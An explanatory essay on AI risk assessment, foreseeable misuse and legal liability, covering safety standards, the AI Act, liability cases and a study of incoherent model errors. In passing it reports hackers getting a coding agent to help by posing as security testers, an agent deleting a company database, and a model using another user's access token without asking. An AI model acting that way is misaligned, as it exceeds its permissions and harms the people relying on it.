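| An assistant that reads ages from hospital records and can't calculate for children, with 1 percent of ages recorded wrongly | 10 | 1.0 |
| An assistant that the firm has retrained and tested for children, with a 0.5 percent error rate | 1,000 | 0.5 |

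On these numbers, the best response to the misuse is to make it an intended use. That would also be the most expensive option, and the firm would need good evidence for the new error rate. Blocking all children's consultations would still leave about one uncaught error a month, because the children would still need their medicine. For this reason, Guide 51 requires care that reducing one risk does not create an intolerable new one.

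The answer depends heavily on the assumption that clinicians catch 90 percent of the assistant's mistakes. If they come to trust it and catch only 80 percent, the number of uncaught errors doubles to ten a month. The 90 percent is probably the least reliable of the figures, since people tend to check a machine less carefully the longer it has been right.

Multiplying probabilities works better for faults whose frequency engineers can measure, such as worn insulation. Guidance from the Bureau of Indian Standards gives the example of an electrical device whose insulation cracks (probability 0.01) and falls off a wire (0.1), after which a user switches the device on (0.1) and removes the cover (0.1). The probability of exposure to the live wire is 1 in 100,000, and the probability that the exposure then kills the user is 0.001. An AI system's wrong answers are more like what the guidance calls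 systematic faults, which recur whenever a particular combination of inputs arises. Engineers have no agreed method for estimating the probability of such faults, and the guidance advises makers to concentrate on preventing them. The dosing arithmetic is therefore more useful for comparing remedies than for predicting how many children will be injured.

It also can't determine whether five errors are too many. ISO 14971 requires makers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk and gives no figures. Guide 51 defines tolerable risk by "the current values of society" and recommends reviewing it when better technology becomes affordable. If competing assistants start refusing patients under 18, an error rate that once seemed tolerable may no longer be tolerable.

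Monitoring after release lets the firm replace some of its estimates with counts. It may be able to check its estimate that 2 percent of consultations would concern children, and complaints such as the pharmacists' emails will show which errors reach patients. The guidance recommends more elaborate monitoring for innovative technologies, whose risks people understand less well. It also notes that the maker becomes better able to anticipate misuse throughout a product's life, which is why a court may later be interested in records of this process.

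### Abnormal use

Designers of screens and buttons can't prevent all misuse. IEC's *Medical devices* (2020), a usability standard known as IEC 62366-1, defines "abnormal use" as a conscious, deliberate act or omission that violates normal use and is "beyond any further reasonable means of user interface-related risk control". Its examples are reckless use, sabotage and deliberate disregard of safety information. Honest mistakes are not abnormal use, so a nurse's use of a device still counts as normal use if she misreads a decimal point.

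The Johner Institute gives the example of a hospital technician who disables a respirator's alarms because they are distracting. It says it does not know why the committee made abnormal use depend on what the maker can control. However, this condition usefully stops a maker from calling the technician's act abnormal merely because it was deliberate. If the respirator gives dozens of false alarms per shift and a better alarm design would prevent most of them, the maker can still reasonably reduce the risk.

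When a use is classed as abnormal, the maker no longer has to improve the user interface to prevent it, but must still deal with the risk. The guidance on ISO 14971 gives the example of a single-use device. Tests show that users understand the warning against reusing it, but that some of them will reuse it anyway. A clearer warning would not help, so the reuse counts as abnormal. But it is also readily predictable, so the maker must still assess the risk and may have to control it in some other way. Some syringes, for example, have a plunger that locks after one injection.

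A company can easily miss this second duty. According to Agarwal, device makers commonly deal with foreseeable misuse by applying the usability standard. If they do only that, they will leave out people who understand the warning and ignore it. Medtec China's *Why human factors terminology needs updating* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance describes abnormal use as abuse or sabotage, which is much narrower than the international definition. A nurse who deliberately skips a safety check to save time might be an abnormal user under the international standard but not under the American guidance.

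### Does deliberate abuse count?

Deliberate misuse can be foreseeable, and the medical and machinery standards treat it that way. The Johner Institute observes that many people take "misuse" to imply bad intentions, although foreseeability doesn't depend on whether the user acted on purpose. AI developers often use the word in this everyday sense. In Google DeepMind's safety plan, for example, misuse means a user telling the system to cause harm. A nurse who enters a child's weight into a program meant only for adults is misusing it by the medical standard's definition, but DeepMind would class the resulting overdose as a mistake.

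ISO 21448 takes the narrowest approach, excluding attempts to cause harm, deliberate alterations, cyberattacks and "feature abuse", meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. The boundary is hard to apply. Some drivers have hung weights on their steering wheels so that the car would register them as holding the wheel. This looks like feature abuse, but it was so predictable that a company sold a device for it, Autopilot Buddy, until the American road safety regulator ordered the company to stop in 2018. A carmaker that ignored the practice because a standard excluded it would be making a poor engineering decision.

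A better reason for handling malicious users separately is that estimates based on chance fail against an attacker, as with the two independent safeguards. A poisoner would choose the question that the assistant answers badly. Carmakers therefore have a separate standard for cyberattacks, but ISO 14971 covers data and systems security in its general procedure.

Security engineers use two methods that begin with the attacker. One is the *misuse case*, which the Norwegian researchers Guttorm Sindre and Andreas Opdahl developed around 2000. It adapts the "use case", a software designer's description of how somebody will use a system, to describe a hostile person, the steps that person would take, and the points at which the system could stop them. For the dosing assistant, a visitor might find an unattended terminal and ask for a fatal dose of a sedative. The designers could make the terminal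 lock itself, log every request and refuse to display any dose above the safe maximum.

A *threat model* covers the whole system. Engineers draw its parts and connections, work out who might want to attack it and what they could do, and then look for weak points. They pay less attention to how often an attack has happened than to whether somebody has the means and a motive. Others may copy a successful attack within days, so a new kind of attack can quickly become common.

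In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers, whom it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state, had used its coding agent against about thirty organisations. They got the model to help partly by pretending to work for a security firm running legitimate tests. Since that report, developers of coding agents cannot reasonably call this kind of deception unforeseeable.

### What the AI Act requires

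Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software or certain medical devices, to estimate the risks that arise in both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. They must reduce risks by design as far as technically feasible, then add controls, and then give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. This is essentially Guide 51's order of priorities. Providers must also describe foreseeable misuse that may create risks in their instructions, and design human oversight with such misuse in mind.

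The Act limits these duties to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, which resembles the limit on abnormal use. The duty to adopt measures refers to the risks identified in intended use but doesn't mention those found under misuse. A provider could therefore argue that it must assess misuse risks but need not act on them. A court would probably reject that argument because it would defeat much of the point of the assessment.

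These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws of their own. The later date would probably apply to the dosing assistant, but its maker would gain little from the delay because EU medical device law already requires makers to reduce the risk of use errors and to monitor their products after sale.

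### When almost every use is intended

The procedure begins with a statement of intended use, which is hard to write for a general-purpose model. People use the same chatbot to plan holidays, write software and ask about their children's medicine. If the developer doesn't specify an intended use, Guide 51 defines it by "generally understood patterns of usage", which for a popular chatbot include almost anything people ask it.

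A broad intended use should make a developer's job harder. A parent who asks a dosing assistant meant only for adults about a child is misusing it. But putting the same question to a general chatbot that its developer advertises as a source of health information is ordinary use, so the developer can't blame a dangerous answer on the parent's failure to follow instructions.

Developers narrow the intended use through terms of service that prohibit activities such as building weapons or hacking. A prohibition gives the developer grounds to close an account, but as a safety measure it belongs with warnings and instructions, which under Guide 51 can't replace safer design or guards. It is particularly unlikely to deter someone planning an attack.

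The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, avoids much of the problem by starting from the harm. Companies that sign it agree to assess whether their most powerful models could contribute to four dangers:

- chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people
- humans losing control of the models

They then work backwards to the scenarios that could lead there, test the models, decide whether the risk is acceptable and keep monitoring after release. A company can do this without listing every use of a chatbot. But the code deals only with large-scale risks, so it would not normally cover a wrong dose for one child. The corresponding legal duties for the most powerful models have applied since August 2025. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules but not these duties.

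Some developers also rely less on guessing what a user intends. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a safety report published with the model in August 2025, explains that the company previously trained models either to help fully or to refuse. This worked poorly when the user's intent was unclear, especially in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, where the same information can serve good and bad purposes. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5 to judge whether its *answer* would be safe. Asked how much of a sedative is dangerous, such a model might explain the warning signs of an overdose and urge the user to call for help, without giving instructions that would help a poisoner. This is closer to safer design than to a guard, because the model doesn't have to determine whether the user means harm.

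Foreseeable misuse fits AI agents less well, because an agent can do damage while somebody is using it as intended. When PocketOS lost its database in April 2026, its coding agent was doing a routine task. Leaving a powerful access token in a file the agent could read might count as foreseeable misuse, since busy programmers often do such things. But the agent's use of the token was a hazard of normal operation, which Guide 51 also requires designers to identify. Anthropic had already reported this hazard in February 2026. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the model the agent was running, described a case in which the model lacked the login it needed for a task, found another user's access token, and used it without asking.

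## When does a foreseeable failure become legal fault?

A foreseeable failure counts as negligence if the maker didn't take a precaution that a reasonable maker would have taken. It counts as recklessness if someone responsible understood the risk and took it without a good enough reason. It seldom counts as knowledge in criminal law, even when the maker can predict the number of injuries quite accurately. Anthropic's system card made something like the PocketOS deletion foreseeable, but that alone doesn't make the company liable, because a court would still have to decide what Anthropic should have done about the risk.

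### The cost of a precaution

A company owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, whether or not they are its customers. Lawfare, a legal publication, points out that this duty already exposes frontier AI developers to negligence suits if they carelessly develop, store or release a system that injures people or damages property. The duty is more limited for emotional harm and damage to reputation.

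Whether a court finds a harm foreseeable depends on the evidence about what a competent person would have known. In 1951 the crew of the *Wagon Mound* carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and two days later the oil caught fire under a wharf where welders were working. The wharf's owner sued and lost, because the trial judge had found that nobody could be expected to know that such oil would burn on water. The owners of two damaged ships sued over the same fire and won in 1966. They presented better evidence that a ship's engineer would have recognised a small risk of fire, and the court held that a reasonable person doesn't ignore even a small risk if avoiding it costs nothing. The wharf's owner had little reason to present such evidence, since it would have made his own welders look careless.

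The American judge Learned Hand expressed this balance as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York Harbor, a tanker's propeller made a hole in it, and it sank with its cargo. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours and so could not call for help. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break loose (*P*), the size of the loss if it did (*L*) and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). An owner is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

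*B* < *P* × *L*.

Hand concluded that the owner should have kept somebody aboard during working hours.

The engineers' figures for the invented dosing assistant fit this formula easily. Its five uncaught errors a month lead to about three lasting injuries a year. Suppose each injury is a loss of $2 million, and the firm could choose one of these measures:

| Measure | Cost a year | Lasting injuries a year | Expected loss a year | Cost plus loss |
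|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 3.0 | $6.0 million | $6.0 million |
| An "adults only" warning | $20,000 | 1.8 | $3.6 million | $3.62 million |
| A screen that blocks patients under 18 | $300,000 | 0.84 | $1.68 million | $1.98 million |
| Ages read from hospital records | $1 million | 0.6 | $1.2 million | $2.2 million |
| Retraining and testing for children | $3 million | 0.3 | $0.6 million | $3.6 million |

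A firm that did nothing would be negligent. So would a firm that stopped at the warning, because the screen costs only $280,000 more than the warning and prevents another $1.92 million of losses. The firm would not be negligent for choosing the screen over retraining, which costs $2.7 million more than the screen and prevents only another $1.08 million of losses. This is true even though retraining looks worthwhile compared with doing nothing, since it costs $3 million and prevents $5.4 million of losses.

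The result depends heavily on the dollar value assigned to a child's kidney injury. At $8 million per injury, retraining would have the lowest total cost, and the screen alone would no longer be enough. American jurors rarely hear the formula. Judges usually tell them to ask what a reasonably careful company would have done, and jurors may well think such a company would spend more than the formula requires to avoid injuring children.

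### Defects and foreseeable misuse

A person injured by a product can sometimes recover damages without proving that anyone was careless. If one bottle leaves the factory cracked, it has a manufacturing defect, and the maker is liable even if it was careful. Foresight matters more for a design defect, which every copy of the product shares. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative could have reduced the product's foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. This test is similar to the Hand formula, but it applies to the product instead of its designers. Some states also let jurors consider whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

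Foreseeable risks include those of foreseeable misuse. Nobody buys a car in order to crash it, but carmakers have to design for crashes.

AI systems are hard to classify under this scheme. If an assistant is trained only on adults' records, every copy gives bad answers about children. This resembles a design defect, although no engineer chose those answers. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) sees a compelling case for treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, so that victims would not have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. More generally, Herbosch argues that tort law needs adjustments for AI but no overhaul. For example, courts already deal with uncertain causes in medical malpractice cases, when it is unclear whether proper treatment would have saved the patient.

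American courts have also disagreed about whether software is a product. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and so allow product liability claims against AI companies. In a press release, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025), Hawley compares such systems to a toy car that breaks and injures a child. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it by then.

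A model state law from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, lists human control mechanisms, safety and security protocols, and rigorous testing before release as factors for deciding whether an AI model is defective. The developer would count as the manufacturer unless someone else had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably.

### The European directive

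The European Union's Directive 2024/2853 makes clear that software is a product. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and a 1985 directive still covers older ones. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, which according to the preamble includes some misuse, such as a lapse of concentration at a machine or the predictable behaviour of children. They must also consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after release.

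An injured person doesn't have to prove the maker was at fault, and the directive makes it easier to prove a defect. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, which will often include its risk file. If the maker refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. A maker can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This test is objective, so it doesn't protect a maker that could have found the defect but never looked. Member states may remove this defence.

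The directive would not have helped most victims of the 2026 break-ins. Only natural persons can claim under it, for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data that they don't use for professional purposes. It also applies only to products that have reached the market or entered service, and the companies were still testing. The AI Liability Directive would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew it as a proposal in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for liability legislation after the recent incidents with AI agents, including harm during testing.

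### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. These details come from the Chinese news report *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (凤凰网, 2026).

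Tesla blamed McGee alone, because he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control, and because Tesla had told drivers in the manual to watch the road. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had designed Autopilot for motorways but let drivers use it elsewhere, did too little to check that they were paying attention, and exaggerated what the system could do. Under the road vehicle standard ISO 21448, McGee's use of Autopilot on a road that was not a motorway would count as direct misuse. Tesla could hardly call that misuse unforeseeable, because in 2017, after an earlier death, the National Transportation Safety Board had recommended that Tesla and other carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

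In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee 67 percent. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Florida allows punitive damages only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence. It defines gross negligence as carelessness so serious that it amounts to conscious disregard of, or indifference to, other people's life, safety or rights. The jury's finding is therefore close to a finding of recklessness, but the plaintiffs did not have to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, as a prosecutor would.

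The trial court let the award stand, and Tesla's appeal was pending in July 2026. That month James Uthmeier, the Florida attorney general who is investigating OpenAI, and the attorneys general of Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. According to 凤凰网, they argued in their brief that excessive punitive damages hinder useful innovation and that Florida law already sets such a limit. If the court applied the limit to Tesla's share of the compensation, the total would fall from about $243 million to about $170 million. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems had died in committee in March.

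### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT for months. His parents sued OpenAI that August for defective design, failure to warn and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, helped him plan his death and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

In its November 2025 reply, OpenAI denied causing his death and blamed, among other things, his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. Its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibited using the service for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI also wrote that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had been at risk before he began using it.

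OpenAI's list combines things that the law treats differently, since a use can be unauthorised and unintended but still foreseeable. California's standard jury instruction makes misuse a full defence only if it was "so highly extraordinary" that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI will have trouble meeting that test. It prohibited conversations about self-harm and trained ChatGPT to respond to them, which it would have done only if it expected some users to start them. It has a better chance of arguing that a safer design would not have prevented the death, or that the jury should reduce the damages because of how the user behaved. Many people would find the second argument distasteful when the user was a suicidal child.

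At the end of 2025 the case was heading for a jury trial, and no court had yet ruled on the misuse defence. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general announced separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and that private plaintiffs filed five more complaints around the same time. Many of the states' accusations resemble those Meta settled in August.

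### From a recorded risk to recklessness

The Ford Pinto prosecution is the best-known attempt to prove recklessness from a company's records. On 10 August 1978, a van hit the back of a 1973 Pinto in northern Indiana. The car caught fire, and three teenagers, Judy, Lyn and Donna Ulrich, died. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the Pinto's fuel tank could leak or rupture in fairly low-speed collisions, and its engineers knew of improvements that cost a few dollars per car. In February 1978, a California jury had awarded $125 million in punitive damages on similar evidence over an earlier Pinto fire, though the judge cut this to $3.5 million.

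The Indiana jury saw much less of that evidence, because the judge excluded most documents about other model years. The law the prosecutors relied on, which covered a failure to act, had been in force only since 1 July 1978, so they had to prove that Ford had recklessly failed to warn owners or repair their cars during the 41 days before the crash. Ford had announced a recall in June and argued that it was carrying it out as fast as it could. It also argued that the van was travelling so fast that no comparable small car would have survived the collision. The jury acquitted Ford in March 1980.

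Ford's acquittal is only weak evidence that jurors won't call a business decision reckless, because the jury might have convicted if it had been able to judge the original design decision on the company's full records.

For AI companies, the contents of a risk file matter less than who read them and what happened next. Four possible entries in the dosing firm's file would have very different effects in court:

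| Entry in the risk file | What it tends to prove |
|---|---|
| "Users may misuse the assistant." | Very little, since any maker could write it |
| Tests find wrong doses in 5 percent of children's consultations, and nobody does anything | Recklessness, if somebody with the power to act understood the result |
| The same tests, followed by a screen that blocks children and a reasoned decision to accept the remaining risk | Reasonable care, unless a much better measure was affordable |
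| A particular children's ward uses the assistant for every patient, and injuries there are practically certain | Knowledge |

If nobody responsible opened the file, the second entry would prove only negligence. A prosecutor would need emails, meeting notes or testimony to show that the warning had reached someone.

### Knowing that somebody will be hurt

The dosing firm expects three lasting injuries a year. If they occur independently, the chance of at least one is 95 percent this year and more than 99.999 percent over the next five years. The firm therefore seems to have the practical certainty that the *Model Penal Code* requires for knowledge, but only that some child will be injured. The chance that any particular child's consultation will end in lasting injury is one in 4,000, so a court would probably not hold that the firm knowingly injured that child.

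The law professor Kenneth Simons calls the firm's awareness "statistical knowledge". In *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), he argues that acting with such knowledge is usually much less blameworthy than acting with the knowledge that a particular person will be harmed, and often not blameworthy at all. For example, a construction company that builds enough skyscrapers can predict that some of its workers will die. If it takes good safety precautions, hardly anyone would say that it knowingly kills them.

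One reason to agree with Simons is that a company's guilt would otherwise depend on its size. A rival with an identical assistant and a hundredth of the customers would expect about one injury every 33 years. The rival would be reckless at most, while the larger firm would count as acting knowingly even though it was no less careful. A prosecutor could also turn recklessness into knowledge by counting injuries over a longer period.

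The other reason is that some predictable harm is justified. Vaccination programmes, ambulances and hospitals injure a few people while helping many more. The Code allows for justified risks under recklessness but not under knowledge, so recklessness is the better category for the dosing firm. The firm can still be guilty if its reasons for taking the risk were poor.

The argument weakens as the group of possible victims shrinks. In civil cases, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* suggests treating harm as intended only if the defendant was substantially certain of injuring a particular person or someone in "a small class of potential victims within a localized area". Thirty children on one ward would probably count as such a class, unlike all the children in a country.

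It also weakens when there is no good reason to take the risk. Suppose a dairy learns that one bottle in a batch of 10,000 contains a deadly poison, and sells the whole batch to avoid the cost of destroying it. Each customer faces a lower risk than a child whose nurse consults the dosing assistant. Yet most people would say the dairy knowingly killed whoever drank the poisoned bottle. The dairy made a single decision about a known danger it could easily have removed. If the dosing firm refuses to spend $300,000 on a screen that would prevent two serious injuries a year, it begins to look more like the dairy than the construction company.

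Unlike carmakers and most other manufacturers, AI companies can learn about individual victims from their messages. The Raines allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence. But a flag that no employee reads doesn't give anyone knowledge, much as the invented firm learned nothing when its support agent closed the pharmacists' emails. A company that doesn't arrange for someone to read its flags may be negligent, or reckless if its managers understood the danger.

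### Reasons not to look

A risk file helps a company that acts on it but can expose one that ignores it to criminal liability. Before testing its assistant on children, the dosing firm might therefore reason that a bad result would force it either to fund an expensive remedy or to keep selling a product it knew was dangerous. If a child is injured, the firm has probably committed no crime under the *Model Penal Code* if it never ran the test, but it may be guilty of reckless assault if it ran the test and ignored the result.

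Jurors may also punish a company merely for weighing lives against money. The most notorious document in the Pinto affair was a 1973 analysis in which Ford compared the $137 million cost of preventing certain fuel leaks with benefits of $49.5 million, counting each life saved as $200,000. By the Hand formula, the change was not worth making. Ford had prepared the analysis for the federal road safety regulator, which was considering a rule about leaks when vehicles rolled over. It covered all American cars and light trucks and used the regulator's value for a life. But to the public it looked like a decision to let people burn, and many people still believe that Ford used it to decide against fixing the Pinto.

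In a 2000 study by the economist W. Kip Viscusi, several hundred people eligible for jury service tended to punish a company more severely if it had carried out a cost-benefit analysis before accepting a risk. They also made higher awards when the company had placed a higher value on each life, even though that should be a sign of greater care. Mock jurors don't hear weeks of evidence, so the size of the effect in real trials is uncertain, but company lawyers have good reason to worry about it.

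American evidence law removes a small part of the problem. If a company makes its product safer after an accident, the victim generally can't use the improvement to prove that the old version was defective. The rule doesn't protect risk assessments the company wrote before the accident. Congress has gone further for hospitals, which can share certain reports on medical errors with approved safety organisations without having to hand them over in most lawsuits. A similar rule could encourage AI companies to share reports of near misses. But if it also covered ordinary test results, it could keep the best evidence of recklessness out of court.

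Wilful blindness covers only the most blatant avoidance of knowledge, such as refusing a spreadsheet of patients' ages. A firm that merely never budgeted for tests on children is probably not wilfully blind.

Ignorance is a much weaker defense in civil court, because negligence depends on what a reasonable company would have known. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held makers of asbestos insulation to the knowledge of an expert in their field and required them to test their products. A dosing firm that skips an obvious test can therefore avoid a criminal charge because of its ignorance and still lose a negligence suit.

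### Duties to assess

Legislators can make risk assessment compulsory, so that a company that skips it breaks the law whatever the assessment would have found. The EU's AI Act will do this for high-risk systems. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The SAFE AI Act would create such duties nationwide. Representatives Sara Jacobs (Democrat), Don Beyer (Democrat) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) published an outline on 19 November 2026. Targeted News Service reported the release of a discussion draft on 2 December. According to a release from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents, with civil penalties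 for violations. States could adopt stronger rules.

A company that must assess its own product can still choose easy tests or describe bad results vaguely. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the draft bill addresses this by placing government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal as well as public deployment. Tests before internal deployment matter because the 2026 break-ins happened before any release. But most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months. The White House is acting faster. Its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

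Compulsory assessment also makes recklessness easier to prove, because managers who have received an outside evaluator's warning can't plausibly say they were unaware of the risk.

### Liability without fault

Strict liability gives companies a different reason to look for dangers. If the dosing firm must pay for every injury, whether or not it knew of the risk, it saves money by finding a cheap remedy early. Several US senators have made the related argument that civil and criminal liability would give AI companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

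The SAFE AI Act draft may include a form of strict liability. Hashim and colleagues say the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and they don't mention any requirement of fault. If there is none, a company in Hugging Face's position could recover its losses without proving that OpenAI had been careless or that anyone there had intended the break-in. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would also make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

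*The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (Weil, 2024) argues that the creators of frontier models should be strictly liable for the harm those models cause. The economist Steven Shavell explained one advantage of strict liability in 1980. Courts applying negligence ask whether a company took the right precautions, but seldom whether it should have engaged in the activity so often, or at all. Under strict liability, the company has to consider that question itself because it pays for all the harm.

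Another model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would apply this rule to catastrophes. It would classify developing, training and releasing frontier models as an abnormally dangerous activity, the category American courts use for blasting with explosives. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that its model had acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. Foreseeability would still matter if the developer had published the model's weights (its internal parameters) for anyone to use. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2026), the developer would then be strictly liable, for five years after release, for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from later versions and uses.

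The main economic argument against strict liability is that developers don't receive all the benefits of what they make. Herbosch calls this "benefit externalization" and considers it one of the few problems that are more serious for AI than for ordinary products. Suppose that each year a free medical assistant earns its developer $10 million, gives patients health benefits worth $200 million, and causes injuries worth $30 million that no reasonable precaution would prevent. Under strict liability the developer would lose $20 million a year and withdraw the assistant, leaving the public worse off. Under negligence the assistant would stay available, but the injured patients would get nothing. The United States has avoided this choice for vaccines by taxing each dose to compensate people with recognised injuries, and something similar might work for medical AI.

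For catastrophes, strict liability has the opposite weakness, because a company can't lose more than it owns. A developer worth $100 billion that might cause $1 trillion of damage has financial reasons to worry about only a tenth of it. Weil has proposed compulsory insurance, and extra damages when a smaller accident shows that a company ran the risk of a catastrophe. Insurers would also want to see the risk file before they set a price. Careful testing would then earn a company a lower premium, provided the insurer could tell a thorough assessment from a superficial one.

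Even under strict liability, a company has some reason to stay ignorant, because it pays only for harm that victims can trace to its product. If the dosing firm suspects that its assistant has been causing mild kidney damage that doctors attribute to other things, a follow-up study could lead to hundreds of claims that nobody would otherwise have made. The firm would still be safer not investigating, unless the law required the study or somebody else carried it out.

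## Will future incidents from deployed AI systems be inadvertent?

Most future harm from deployed AI systems will probably be unintended by the companies that build and run them, but less and less of it will be inadvertent. Developers now test their models for dangerous behaviour, publish much of what they find and hear from outside reviewers, so when a model does harm, somebody responsible will often have known that it might. Harm that users intend, such as fraud, will also continue and may well make up most recorded incidents.

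Researchers disagree more about what will cause the worst harm. Some expect it to come from erratic mistakes, others from people misusing AI, AI systems pursuing aims nobody wanted them to have, or competition between companies and countries. These causes roughly match Google DeepMind's four areas of risk. The forecasts are hard to compare because some concern everyday incidents and others concern catastrophes. For example, in a year with a million botched refunds and one AI-assisted attack on a power grid, forecasts of accidents and forecasts of misuse would both be correct.

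### Wrong in one way or in many

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) make the most developed case for expecting accidents. They did the research in a fellowship programme at Anthropic and presented it at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They asked whether AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by taking actions that don't further any goal, which they call being a "hot mess".

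Their method is to give a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely the answers scatter around their own average. In the simplest version, which squares the distances,

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the right dose of a drug is 10 milligrams, and three AI assistants each answer the same question four times:

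| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 4, 16, 7, 13 | 10 | 0 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 100% |
| 4, 10, 7, 7 | 7 | 9 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 33% |

If the correct dose is 10 milligrams, an assistant that always answers 7 has only bias. One that answers 4, 16, 7 and 13 is right on average, so all of its error is variance, but a patient who gets 16 milligrams still receives 6 milligrams too much.

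Hägele and colleagues call the share in the last column "error-incoherence". It measures how much of a model's error comes from variance, not the size of that error. An assistant with a bias² of 0.1 and a variance of 0.4 would make far smaller errors than any of these three, yet variance would account for 80 percent of its error.

The two kinds of error need different remedies. Averaging corrects the scattered answers, whose mean is exactly 10, but not the repeated sevens. In one experiment, researchers collected 320 answers to each question from OpenAI's o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to the size of the group, and bias stayed the same. An agent that acts in the world can seldom use this remedy, because an action such as deleting a database can't be averaged with other attempts.

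The other models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. They answered multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, and questions about AI safety, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. Some also worked on 500 real software problems. The researchers collected at least 30 attempts at each task and, for the multiple-choice questions, used a related formula that compares probabilities instead of squared distances.

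In all of these settings, variance made up a larger share of the error when a model reasoned for longer or took more actions. This might only mean that hard questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than usual were much less consistent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate.

The results on model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest questions, though the latter trend was noisy. The researchers also trained very small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, which means they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue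 it consistently.

*The Hot Mess of AI* forecasts in its abstract that AI systems will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable misbehaviour, but will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. In a blog post, Hägele and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

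The finding about length matters because companies are giving agents longer tasks. If each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a wild action that nothing corrects, a 50-step task has about a 5 percent chance of going wrong, and a 1,000-step task has about a 63 percent chance.

### The critics and the replies

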